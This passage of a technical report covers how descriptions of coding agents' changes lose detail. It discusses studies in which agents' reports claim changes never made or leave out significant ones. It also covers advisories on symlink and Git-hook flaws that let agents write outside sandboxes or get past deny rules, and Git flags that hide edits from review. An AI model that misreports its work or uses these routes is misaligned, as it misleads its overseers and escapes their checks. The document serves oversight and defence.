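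A summarizer that has to shorten its input can select code by what the code does instead of by size. MalTotal, which Zhao and colleagues built after the pilot, finds sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a network connection. It then works backward from each one through the code that supplies the data, sets the conditions and makes the calls. This reduced the token count by 94%, and the system achieved an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93.1% across the five languages.

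MalTotal analyzes the current version of the code, while a summarizer has to describe what changed. The new version of the web shop no longer contains the authorization check, so searching it would find the unprotected route but not the deleted lines. A summarizer using this method would also have to apply it to the old version and compare the results.

### Splitting the input and reporting the cuts

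A summarizer can split a large pull request across several model calls instead of compressing it. Kredo describes an extended mode that does this for PR-Agent's code suggestions. Qodo documents a similar paid feature for descriptions, which combines the results of several calls to cover more files.

Splitting a change record across several calls costs more and can separate changes that belong together. If the model reads `src/routes.js` in one call and `config/access.yaml` in another, it can't tell from either call that an unprotected route and anonymous access were introduced together. A final call that combines the partial summaries can connect the two changes only if both summaries mention the relevant detail. Grouping related files in the same call reduces this risk.

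When a tool cuts something, it should tell both the model and the reader. Qodex's *Limits and caveats* describes a review service that cuts diffs at 200 KB. The service tells the model about the cut so that it can avoid claims about the whole pull request. It also prints "diff truncated at 200KB" below the summary. LazyLLM's *git review pipeline* cuts only between files, so the model never receives a partial diff of a file, and adds a warning to the review.

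A notice such as "diff truncated at 200KB" is itself a generic description. The tool knows which parts it sent, so it can be specific at almost no cost. For the web shop, it could add this note without another call to the model:

> The model received the full diffs of `src/orders.js` and `src/format.js`. It received the diff of `src/routes.js` except for one hunk that deletes 12 lines. It received only the names of `config/access.yaml` and `src/legacy.js`.

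## Changes the summarizer received but described vaguely

In the web shop example, the line "updates the access configuration" was vague because the model had received only the name of `config/access.yaml`. A model that receives the whole diff, which shows `anonymous_read` changing from `false` to `true`, can still write the same line. In that case the detail is lost in the wording stage, so a larger context window or a wider capture scope will not restore it.

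To find where a detail was lost, a developer needs the exact text that the summarizer sent to the model. If that text contains the change but the description omits it or names only its category, the loss happened at the wording stage. Without the saved text, the developer can't rule out an exclusion list or a size limit as the cause, and those need different fixes.

### What makes a description generic

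A description of a change is generic if it is true but would remain true if another change took its place, one that the reader would handle differently. "Updates the access configuration" fits opening the shop's data to every visitor, and it would fit closing it just as well. The table compares four descriptions of the same change:

| Description | Kind | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Visitors can now read data without logging in" | Specific | Decide whether to accept the change |
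| "Updates the access configuration" | Generic | Open the file to find out |
| "Visitors now have to log in to read data" | False | Compare the statement with the diff |
| "Adds discount rules and two routes" | Omission | Nothing, since no line points to the file |

A short description can still be specific. "Reformats 40 files with the project's formatter and changes nothing else" may cover thousands of lines, but it rules out the changes a reader would worry about. Such a description is legitimate if a program has checked that nothing else changed.

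How specific a description needs to be depends on the reader. "Raises the request timeout" is enough for most developers, but an operator who has to adjust another server to match needs the number. Reviewers also need to know which changes deserve attention. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models present high-risk and low-risk code with the same confidence. A list of equally bland descriptions also fails to distinguish risky changes from safe ones.

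### Three hard cases

The summary "Update configuration" can describe a new log level or a new database address. A summarizer can parse both versions of the file and print each changed key with its old and new values, so the model doesn't have to choose which values to include. For a password, it should report that the key's value changed without printing the value.

A description like "Refresh dependencies" can hide a new package among routine upgrades. In 2018, a commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which contained a backdoor for stealing the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. According to *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the commit message described a routine update. Naming flatmap-stream would have given readers a package to look up, though it would not have exposed the backdoor.

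The description "fix permissions" doesn't show whether a change expanded or restricted access. Suppose a service cannot read its key file, and an agent changes the mode from 0600 to 0644. The error disappears, but every account on the machine can now read the key. Changing 0644 to 0600 would also count as fixing permissions. The word "fix" adds a judgment that the record doesn't support. A better description is "every account can now read `service.key`, which only its owner could read before". Git records neither mode, so the summarizer needs a record of the file's actual permissions.

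### How often agents' descriptions fall short

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. It scored each description on whether its length suits the amount of changed code, whether the file types it mentions changed, and whether its language fits the type of task. By this combined score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

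These figures probably understate the problem. Gong and colleagues labeled a sample of 600 pull requests by hand, and the score flagged only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions. They also counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned, and a description that omits one of several changes will often be partly aligned.

They then classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand:

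- 45.4% described changes that the agent had not made.
- 22.0% left out significant changes.
- 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

Omissions were more common for some agents, reaching 52.8% of Cursor cases. Because the score had selected many of the 432 cases, the percentages show what kinds of problems it found but can't be used as rates for all pull requests.

Studies that measure textual similarity report more favorable results. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but agents did slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request scores compare descriptions with commit messages, so a change missing from both would not lower the score.

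*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares descriptions directly with diffs and finds them highly similar, with one measure averaging 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But each score covers an entire text, so a missing line about `anonymous_read` would hardly affect it.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. They had an agent work on 37 real programming issues and stopped it at four points in each. A language model extracted facts from the full record up to that point and wrote questions about them. The same model then answered 4,799 questions twice, scoring 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the agent's reports.

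Two people examined a sample of 195 facts that the reports failed to convey. One attributed 55% of the loss to facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail and 42% to facts that they didn't mention at all. The other attributed 59% and 34%. In one task, the report mentioned a test with a fake version of the database program `psql` but not that the agent had written two scripts for different purposes, so the model could not answer a question about the scripts.

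The facts behind the 52.0% include failed attempts, test results and risks as well as changes to files, so the figure does not measure coverage. A model wrote the questions and could have favored details that no supervisor needs, but the gap was still 36 points on 125 questions that two models had independently rated as relevant to supervision.

When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a change to reports that lacked detail, the score stayed practically the same. Adding evidence from the record raised the score 19 points above the mention alone, but some of this gain was inevitable because they chose the evidence knowing the correct answers.

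### Why a missing line is harder to find than a false one

A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because the reader knows where to look. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll". Anyone who checked how the list loads more entries would have found a "Load more" button instead. If the report had left out the list, a reader could have found the omission only by checking every change in the diff against the report.

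Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. Their detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, lists the claims in a report and compares each with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when given only a one-sentence request. Neither figure covers omissions, so a report containing only true sentences would pass even if it left out half of the changes.

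CodeFuse-CommitEval, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes both kinds of error. They took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter correct messages according to seven rules. The model then wrote its own message for each diff and compared it with the others, and the researchers discarded every sample whose label this comparison did not confirm. This left 32,160 consistent messages and 19,967 inconsistent ones.

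Six open models received each message with its diff and had to decide whether the two were consistent. The three with the highest accuracy were gpt-oss-20B, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The others were Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the basic prompt, the average detection rates were:

| Alteration of the message | Messages | All six models | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file name | 189 | 73% | 87% |
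| Wrong component | 5,242 | 69% | 86% |
| Invented additional change | 4,140 | 66% | 91% |
| Wrong operation, such as "remove" for "add" | 6,856 | 66% | 77% |
| Significant change left out | 176 | 64% | 80% |
| Wrong function name | 381 | 61% | 77% |
| Wrong purpose | 2,983 | 47% | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues state that the models detected 85.95% of the inconsistent messages, but their results by type show that the models caught 63.8% of them and that 85.95% is the share of consistent messages the models accepted.

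The best three models each detected invented changes more often than omitted ones, by 10 to 15 percentage points. Llama and Mistral did the opposite, and there were only 176 omissions, so the evidence is modest. The messages averaged 85 characters, and few messages that short mention several changes, so there was rarely one to remove. The models did much worse at detecting a wrong purpose, which a diff often can't reveal, than at detecting an omission.

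None of the seven rules replaces a specific message with a vague one. When Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand, they accepted "update some code" as equivalent to a message about adding or removing code. By that standard, "update configuration" would be consistent with almost any change to a settings file, and a model could score perfectly on this benchmark without ever flagging a generic description.

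Stronger evidence on omissions comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

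Rewording the prompt and letting several runs vote did not make detection usable. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark in which models had to find removed text, placeholders at the gaps also improved results substantially.

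This weakness may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

A description of a code change is easier to check than a summary of a consultation, because the diff already lists the changes and a program can compare it with the description hunk by hunk. To catch vague lines as well, the program has to check the description for specific details, such as the new value of `anonymous_read`.

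### What developers noticed on a map of the changes

A diagram can also reveal changes that the agent's account leaves out. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that maps a program's modules and connections after each edit by an agent and highlights what the agent added, modified or removed. Users can zoom from the whole system down to single components. Twelve developers who regularly worked with coding agents used the tool for a week on their own projects.

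Several used the map to check that an agent had changed only what they expected. Others found surprises:

- One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. A "-1" in the map's legend led to the discovery that the agent had removed an audio warning.
- Another had asked for a website to be split into modules. The map showed no new modules, and running the code confirmed that the attempt had broken it.
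- A third found that the agent had not updated the loading and evaluation scripts of a machine-learning project, which explained why the results had barely improved.

Ten of the 12 reported more confidence in their own understanding of the code, but only two said that they trusted the agent more.

The study had no common task, didn't compare Rasoi with ordinary diffs or written summaries, and didn't count the changes that the maps missed. It therefore can't show whether Rasoi finds more than a careful reading of the diff would.

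The maps also cover only code structure. Changing `anonymous_read` adds no module or connection, so a map would at most mark a component as modified, which is still a generic description. The maps don't cover file permissions or scheduled jobs at all. The coding agent also produces the data for the map, so a change that it overlooks in its report may be missing from the map too.

### Will stronger models close the gap?

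There is some reason to expect improvement. In CodeFuse-CommitEval, Kimi-K2 detected 85% of the omissions, while the much smaller Llama model detected 26%. The pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb studied date from July 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved since.

But Xu and colleagues' results suggest that ability is not the main limit. When they put the same questions directly to the agent that had done the work, it scored 93.6%, yet its reports conveyed little more than half of the information. A stronger model might choose better what to include, but it can also take on longer tasks with more to report. The average number of facts missing from the reports rose from 9.4 at the first stopping point to 22.3 at the fourth.

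Changing what the model is asked to summarize can help without changing the model. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, adding another free-form summary to the reports raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%. Adding a summary that had to cover specified categories raised it to 68.6%, but that summary was more than three times as long. When the two summaries were about the same length, the one with specified categories raised the score to 56.4%.

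A convincing test of the objection would give several generations of models the same saved inputs and the same length limit, then count specific, generic, false and missing descriptions in each state channel. The gap would be closing if generic and missing descriptions became rarer without an increase in false ones. The test would need both small and large tasks, and repeated runs, since a model can mention a change once and omit it the next time. Xu and colleagues come closest. They compared two models on 12 issues and found a gap between record and reports of 52.2 points for HY4-preview and 52.7 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, but they did not test the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

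## Symlinks, hard links and other path indirection

A description can give an exact path and still name the wrong file, because several paths can lead to the same file. For example, "Edited `config/local.json`" looks like a local change, but if that path leads to a file outside the project, the edit can change another program's settings.

### Named path, resolved path and file object

When a program opens a symlink, the kernel follows the path stored in it. A hard link is an additional name for an existing inode. Neither name is the original, and deleting one leaves the file reachable under the other. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second location. The kernel keeps bind mounts in its table of mounted filesystems, so the files themselves contain no record of them. Docker uses bind mounts to give a container access to a host folder.

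Suppose the logging service has a symlink, `config/local.json`, that leads to a settings file in a developer's home directory. That file also has a second name, the hard link `/srv/reports/logger.json`, which a reporting program reads. An agent opens `config/local.json` and changes the log level. Three different things now have a claim to be "the file":

| | In the example |
|---|---|
| Named path, which the agent asked for | `config/local.json` |
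| Resolved path, after the kernel has followed every symlink | `/home/ana/dotfiles/logger.json` |
| File object, whose contents change | Inode 81234 on device 2050 |

The agent's edit log contains the named path because the agent passed that path to its editing tool, and a system-call trace usually contains it for the same reason. Neither records the home directory or the reporting program, whose settings have also changed.

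The effect also depends on how a program saves the file. A program that writes into the existing file changes the content seen under every name that leads to it. GNU `sed -i`, by default, writes a new file and gives it the old name. Running it on `config/local.json` replaces the symlink with an ordinary file and leaves the developer's settings unchanged. Both operations fit the description "changed the log level in `config/local.json`".

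According to CS50's *symlink*, a copy of the Linux manual page, an ordinary symlink on Linux always has mode 0777, which the system ignores. A summarizer that reports a new link as "writable by everyone" therefore raises a false alarm. `chmod` normally follows the link, so a permission change that names the link applies to its target.

### How Git stores a symlink

Git gives a symlink the type 120000 and stores the target path as its content. Pearce (2007), in *Symbolic link documentation*, told a user that Git generally treats symlinks as though they were plain text files. When the agent repoints `config/current.json` in the logging upgrade, the diff looks like this:

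```
diff --git a/config/current.json b/config/current.json
index 4c1f0aa..b7730de 120000
--- a/config/current.json
+++ b/config/current.json
@@ -1 +1 @@
-logging-3.4.json
\ No newline at end of file
+logging-3.8.json
\ No newline at end of file
```

In a Git diff, a new symlink appears as one added line plus `new file mode 120000` in the header, but it can change every setting that a service reads.

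The Git file mode 120000 is the only clear sign that the file is a link. A summarizer that receives only diff hunks, such as those from GitHub's API, could mistake the change for an edit to an unusually short JSON file. It can look up the type separately with `git ls-files --stage`, which prints the mode of every file in the index.

Moving a symlink can change its destination without changing its content. The kernel resolves a relative target such as `logging-3.8.json` from the directory that contains the link. If an agent moves the link `current.json` from `config/` to the top of the project, it points to a file that doesn't exist. Git reports a rename with 100% similarity and prints no changed lines.

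Git can check out symlinks as small text files containing the target path on systems that don't support symlinks. An agent that writes settings into such a file overwrites the path, and Git still records the result as a symlink. The link will be broken on a colleague's Linux machine.

A write through a link is harder to find than a change to the link itself. Pearce explains that Git, unlike the archiving program tar, has no option to follow a symlink and store what it points to. In *will git add support symlinks file*, hyaray committed a link to a file outside the repository and expected Git to show the file's text, `hello`, but Git showed the file's path.

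`git diff` prints nothing for the edit to `config/local.json` because the link still has the same target path and the file with the new log level is not in the repository. If the target had been a tracked file, `git diff` would have shown the change under the target's own path.

Git doesn't record that two hard-linked names share an inode, and it treats each as an ordinary file. If one name is inside the project and the other is outside it, the diff shows the full text of a change made through either name, but not that a second program uses the same file.

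Git's developers considered adding checks for symlinks at `.gitmodules`, the file that lists a project's nested repositories, but decided to forbid them. According to a Git commit message, such a link could let Git write to a file outside the repository.

### Why restoring a checkpoint skips links

When Claude Code skips symlinks and hard links while restoring a checkpoint, it leaves the files' current contents in place and, according to Anthropic, shows the warning "Restored the code, but skipped N files". Anthropic says common examples are configuration files that a dotfile manager links into a project and files that the package manager pnpm hard-links.

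Skipping linked files is the safer choice for a restore. pnpm hard-links package files from a shared store into each project, so writing old contents into one of these files could change other projects. Replacing the linked file with an ordinary one would avoid that, but would break the link that the dotfile manager or pnpm had set up. A symlink's target may also have changed since the checkpoint, in which case the old contents would end up in the wrong file.

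The agent's change nevertheless remains. Suppose an agent adapts `src/logger.js` to version 3.8 and edits the settings through `config/current.json`. A restore returns the source code to its 3.4 version but leaves the agent's edits in the settings. "All changes undone" would then be false, and the service may not start.

The warning gives the number of skipped paths but doesn't list them. To get a list, a user has to turn on debug logging before the restore. A summarizer could take the paths from this log and write "`config/current.json` still has this session's edits". Anthropic advises users to reverse such an edit by hand or ask the agent to do it.

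### Advisories for coding agents and file servers

Confusing the named path with the resolved path has also caused security flaws. In 2025 and 2026, public advisories described link-handling flaws in at least six tools that give AI agents access to files. These flaws concern file access rather than descriptions of changes, but a tool that checks the wrong path will probably also report the wrong path.

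Symlinks could get around restrictions in several tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), the filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI models to other software, could give access to unintended files through links inside permitted directories. Release 2025.7.1 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes a similar problem in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which could follow links out of its permitted working directory. The security company JFrog, not OpenAI, assigned that identifier. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported missing symlink validation in Language Servers, the software behind its Amazon Q Developer plugins. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives version 1.69.0 as the fix and lists no workaround.

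Fixing one link flaw may not be enough, as Claude Code's history shows. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reports that the agent could still access a file through a link after a user had explicitly denied it access, a flaw that version 1.0.120 fixed. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described another failure to enforce deny rules through symlinks. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* describes a sandbox flaw that let a sandboxed command and the main program together write outside the workspace without asking the user, though neither could do so alone. Version 2.1.64 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* reports another sandbox flaw, involving Git worktrees, which version 2.1.163 fixed.

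Checks can also fail when they can't find a link's destination. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549*, versions of the code editor Cursor before 3.0 resolved a path before writing, but used the original path if resolution failed. GitLab's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) reports a related problem in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with links whose target didn't exist yet. A tool that can't determine where a write will go should refuse it or ask the user.

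Asking a user to approve a change helps only if the prompt names the right file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Wiz Research found symlinks could make approval prompts in six assistants misleading. An approval prompt is a change description that the user reads before the change, so including the resolved path is at least as important there as in a summary.

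### Recording the file that changed

A recorder has to resolve the path when the write happens. Suppose `config/current.json` is a symlink to the 3.4 settings file, and the agent edits the settings through it, then repoints it to the 3.8 file. A summarizer that resolves the link at the end of the task will attribute the edit to the 3.8 file, which never changed.

Resolving the path immediately before the write shortens the gap, but another process can still change the link after the check and before the write. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. OpenClaw had one in its function for writing inside a permitted directory, and GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) reports that it could create or empty files outside that directory.

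The remedy is to open the file first and check what was opened. An open file has a descriptor, a number that stays attached to the same file object even if someone repoints the link. For an existing file, an editing tool can proceed as follows:

1. Open the file without emptying it.
2. Ask the kernel for the descriptor's current path, device number, inode number and link count.
3. Refuse the write if the file is outside the permitted directory.
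4. Write through the same descriptor.
5. Log these values together with the named path.

Step 1 matters because many programs empty a file as they open it, so the damage is done before the check runs. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* describes a similar fix for file reads in OpenClaw, which now checks that the opened file is within the permitted directory before returning any data.

The fix has to cover every operation. OpenClaw had protected some file operations in this way, but OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw* reports that removing files and creating directories still relied on an earlier check. These operations act on a name in a directory, so a tool has to open and check the parent directory, then act relative to that directory's descriptor.

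Linux can enforce part of this itself. The system call `openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, opens a file under restrictions that the caller chooses. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* lists these flags, among others:

| Flag | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses any path that leaves the starting directory | Also rejects absolute links that lead back into it |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting directory as `/` | An absolute link can open a different file than it does for other programs |
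| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses symlinks anywhere in the path | Fails on projects that use links normally |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross mount points, including bind mounts | Fails on projects with mounted subdirectories |

The older flag `O_NOFOLLOW` checks only the last part of a path, so the kernel still follows symlinks in parent directories. With the first two flags in the table, the kernel returns an error if a race prevents it from ruling out an escape through `..`, and the caller can then retry.

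An editing tool can allow symbolic links that stay within the project and ask about those that lead out of it. Refusing all symbolic links would be simpler, but they are so common that using `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` indiscriminately can break systems that worked before, according to the Linux man-pages.

None of the flags helps with hard links. A hard link inside the project is an ordinary name there, with no other path to resolve. OpenClaw's workspace restriction, which is off by default, missed hard links to outside files, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026). According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512*, the fix makes these checks reject hard-linked files for both reading and writing. That closes the gap, but it may also prevent an agent from reading packages that pnpm has installed.

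A recorder can detect hard links by using device and inode numbers. Two paths with the same device and inode numbers lead to the same file, and a link count above one means that the file has other names. The count doesn't include their paths, so finding them can require searching the whole filesystem. The recorder also has to record the numbers at the time of the write, because a filesystem can reuse an inode number after the file is deleted.

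Bind mounts need a separate check because resolving a path inside one gives the path where the directory appears, not its original location, and the device and inode numbers look normal. The recorder can save the kernel's mount table with the other evidence. Inside a container, this table may not fully identify the host folder, so the program that started the container should supply that information.

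With these values, the description of the example could read:

> The agent changed the log level through `config/local.json`, a symlink to `/home/ana/dotfiles/logger.json`, which is outside the project. That file has one other hard link, which the recorder did not look for.

An agent's editing tool can follow this procedure, but `npm install` and most shell commands open files in their own way. To cover them, a recorder has to observe system calls and save the resolved path and inode at each write. If it reads the path from the call and then resolves it in a separate process, it has the same race as before, so it needs the file object that the kernel opened.

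## Git's own state outside the tracked files

In the logging upgrade, the agent wrote its new hook to `.git/hooks/pre-commit`. Git does not track the `.git` directory, which also holds settings and records that determine which programs Git runs, which files `git status` lists and which history `git log` prints.

### What `.git` holds

The table follows the repository layout in Git's manual, with stashes added. The commands in the last column display the state without changing it.

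| State | What it can change | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Local configuration | Where a push goes, and which programs Git runs | `git config --list --show-origin` |
| Hooks | What runs before or after a commit, merge or push | `ls -l "$(git rev-parse --git-path hooks)"` |
| Index | What the next commit will contain, and which files Git checks for edits | `git ls-files --stage` and `git ls-files -v` |
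| Stashes | Where unfinished edits are, once someone has set them aside | `git stash list` |
| Reflogs | Whether anyone can find a branch's earlier positions | `git reflog show --all` |
| Extra worktrees | Which other directories hold a checked-out copy of the project | `git worktree list` |
| Replacement refs | Which object Git uses in place of another | `git replace --list` |
| Local exclude file | Which new files `git status` leaves out | `cat "$(git rev-parse --git-path info/exclude)"` |

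The same directory also holds `info/attributes`, which can suppress text diffs.

Stashes can cause a description to miss the user's own work. For example, an agent might stash a developer's unfinished edits to run the tests on a clean working tree. If the agent doesn't restore them, `git diff` prints nothing and a description based on its output will omit the edits, although `git stash list` still shows the stash. An extra worktree has a similar effect, because `git diff` in one worktree does not show uncommitted edits in another.

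A replacement ref changes the history that Git displays. If a commit has one, `git log` prints the replacement's message and date under the original commit's ID. Developers use replacement refs to join an old project's history to a newer repository. `git --no-replace-objects log` prints the original commits.

In submodules and extra worktrees, `.git` is a text file containing the path of the real Git directory. A recorder that copies `.git` there saves only that path. It has to run `git rev-parse --git-dir` and `git rev-parse --git-common-dir` to find the actual directories.

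### Programs that Git starts during ordinary work

According to Git's manual, Git ignores a hook that lacks the executable bit. `git init` also installs sample hooks, which stay inactive until someone removes `.sample` from their names. Setting a permission bit or renaming a file can therefore activate a hook without changing its contents.

The `core.hooksPath` setting changes the directory where Git looks for hooks. A team can set it to a tracked directory such as `.githooks` so that everyone receives the same scripts. When someone adds a script there, the diff doesn't include the line in `.git/config` that makes Git run it.

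Other settings also specify programs for Git to run. `core.fsmonitor` can name one that reports which files have changed, so Git doesn't have to check every file in a large project. A filter's "clean" command is another. Git runs these programs with the user's permissions, and a plain `git status` can be enough to start one, so a single line of configuration can affect what runs on a developer's machine many times a day.

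Security flaws in coding agents have involved both Git hooks and settings. MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-26268, reports that Cursor before version 2.5 did not properly protect Git's settings and hooks, so a manipulated agent could cause commands to run outside the sandbox. In September 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) and *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) described flaws in how OpenAI's Codex handled a repository's local configuration. A month earlier, OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) had described a similar flaw in the command that the agent goose uses to collect a diff for review.

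A summarizer faces the same risk when it runs `git diff` in the agent's repository, because Git uses local configuration that the agent may have changed. The summarizer can turn off the file monitor for one call with `git -c core.fsmonitor=false`, but filters and diff drivers stay active. Running every Git command on that repository inside a sandbox is safer.

Most hooks and filters are harmless, and many projects depend on them. Git LFS, an extension for large files, works through filters, and hook managers often install their hooks along with a project's other packages. A description should identify each new program and when Git will run it, without treating it as an attack. For a hook, it should also include the fact that the hook applies only to this copy of the repository, since commits do not carry hooks to anyone else.

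### Two flags that hide edits to tracked files

Each tracked file has an entry in the index, and two flags on that entry can keep edits to the file out of `git status`, `git diff` and `git diff HEAD`.

Suppose the logging service tracks `config/dev.json`, which contains a database address. A developer sets the assume-unchanged flag on the file to keep a personal address from cluttering the status output. An agent later changes the log level in the same file. `git status` shows a clean working tree, and `git commit -a` omits the edit. Tests on this machine use the new log level, but colleagues who receive the commits still have the old one, so "all tests pass" may not hold for them.

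The assume-unchanged flag is meant for filesystems where checking files is slow. A user who sets it "promises not to change the file", according to Git's manual, so Git does not check the copy on disk.

The skip-worktree flag is for sparse checkouts, which are working trees with only some of a project's files. It stops Git from treating a missing file as a deletion. If a file with this flag is present and someone edits it, `git status` normally omits the edit. In a sparse checkout, however, Git clears the flag when it finds the file on disk, so `git status` shows the edit.

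`git ls-files -v` reveals both flags by printing a letter before each path:

```
H src/logger.js
h config/dev.json
S config/staging.json
```

In the output of `git ls-files -v`, a capital H marks an ordinary tracked file, a lowercase letter marks one with assume-unchanged, and S marks one with skip-worktree. The letters don't show whether anyone has edited the file. To find out, a recorder can run `git hash-object config/dev.json`, which computes an ID from the contents on disk, and compare the result with the ID that `git ls-files --stage` prints for that path.

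Either flag can be set without any intent to conceal changes. If `core.ignoreStat` is `true`, Git sets assume-unchanged on files that it updates. Developers also set both flags by hand to ignore local edits, commonly to configuration files, according to *doc*, the commit that added a warning about this to Git's manual. The flags are unreliable for that purpose because some Git operations check the files anyway. The manual recommends committing a sample configuration file and having each developer edit a copy under an ignored filename.

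### Why ignored files matter

The recommended arrangement avoids the flags, but it puts the local settings in a file that Git doesn't track at all.

According to Git's manual, Git's standard ignore rules come from `.gitignore` files in the project, `.git/info/exclude`, and a global file that applies to all of a user's repositories. If a new file matches one of these rules, `git status` does not list it and `git add .` skips it. The diff shows edits to a tracked `.gitignore`, but not edits to `.git/info/exclude` or the global file.

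Projects usually ignore build output and downloaded packages because anyone can recreate them. They also ignore files that hold passwords and access keys, which should not be in a shared history, or local settings, which differ between developers. Many projects keep both in an ignored file named `.env`. If an agent changes the database address there, the service may start writing to the production database while the diff stays empty. OpenDev's shadow repository also misses this edit.

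`git ls-files --others --ignored --exclude-standard` lists the ignored files. Adding `--directory` shortens the list by printing only the name of an ignored directory such as `node_modules` instead of every file in it. `git check-ignore -v <path>` prints the rule that matched the path and the file that contains the rule.

These commands show which ignored files exist, but not which ones changed, because Git has no earlier version to compare them with. To detect changes, a recorder has to hash the files before the task. For settings files, it can save a hash of each value, which lets the summarizer write "the value of `DATABASE_URL` in `.env` changed" without exposing a password.

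### Is a repository good evidence about an agent that can write to it?

Every command in this section reads data that the agent may be able to change. If the agent can write to the directory that holds the history, the history is weak evidence of what it did. A summarizer that relies on an altered branch or reflog will describe the altered version.

The agent can do this without intending to, since `git commit --amend` replaces the last commit and a rebase can replace a dozen. A more common problem is that the comparison's starting point moves. If the agent commits its work to `main`, comparing against `main` shows no changes, just as `git diff HEAD` does.

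The objection is weaker for old commits. A commit's ID is a hash of its files, its message and the IDs of its parents, so changing an old commit produces a different ID. Before the task, a recorder can save the current commit's full ID outside the repository, then use it instead of `main` as the starting point. `git fsck` can check that the stored objects still match their IDs. The recorder also has to ignore replacement refs when it reads the commit, since they can make Git return different contents under the same ID.

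No such hash protects the local configuration, the hooks, the index flags or the reflogs. Evidence about these needs another safeguard, which has to allow for everything that an agent's normal use of Git writes to `.git`:

| Operation | What it writes |
|---|---|
| `git add` | Objects and the index |
| `git commit` | Objects, the index, the branch and reflogs |
| `git stash` | Objects, the index, the stash and its reflog |
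| `git push -u` | The local record of the remote branch, and the configuration |
| `git worktree add` | Data about the new worktree, and often a new branch |
| Installing a hook manager | Hooks, the configuration or both |

#### An external copy of the repository

A copy that the agent cannot write to interferes least with the agent's work, because the agent can still commit, amend and stash freely in its own repository.

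The copy's value as evidence depends on how it was made. A clone preserves commits, branches and tags. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, an ordinary clone does not preserve the source repository's `.git/config`. It also omits hooks, index flags, reflogs and ignored files. Copying the whole project directory keeps all of these, but it takes more space and duplicates any passwords in the ignored files.

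The agent's credentials must also not let it change the copy. An agent that can force-push can replace a branch on the server with a different history, so the server's copy has the same weakness as the local one. Forbidding force-pushes everywhere would obstruct agents that rebase a feature branch before review. A team can instead forbid them only on `main` and have the recorder save each pushed version of the other branches in a repository that the agent can't access.

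#### A protected Git directory

Making all of `.git` read-only suits an agent that edits files and leaves commits to the user. It is too strict for most other work, since even `git add` fails.

A sandbox can protect Git's configuration and hooks and leave the rest of Git's state writable. The agent can then stage and commit normally, but `git push -u` cannot save the upstream branch, and the hook in the logging upgrade needs the user's approval. These interruptions are acceptable if they are rare, because a person can judge each one. However, a project that reinstalls its hooks with every package update would produce many pointless requests.

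Git can change its configuration file even when the file is read-only, because it saves a new version under a temporary name and then renames it over the old one, which requires write access only to the directory. The sandbox therefore has to block replacement of the file as well as writes to it. If the agent is to commit, the sandbox must leave the index and refs writable, so the agent can still change index flags and replacement refs.

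Giving the agent its own clone avoids many of these conflicts. The user fetches the finished commits, and the agent's hooks and settings stay in the clone. An extra worktree shares hooks and most configuration with the main one, so it does not provide this separation. However, a new clone has no ignored files, so tests that need `.env` fail until someone supplies a suitable version.

#### A before-and-after manifest

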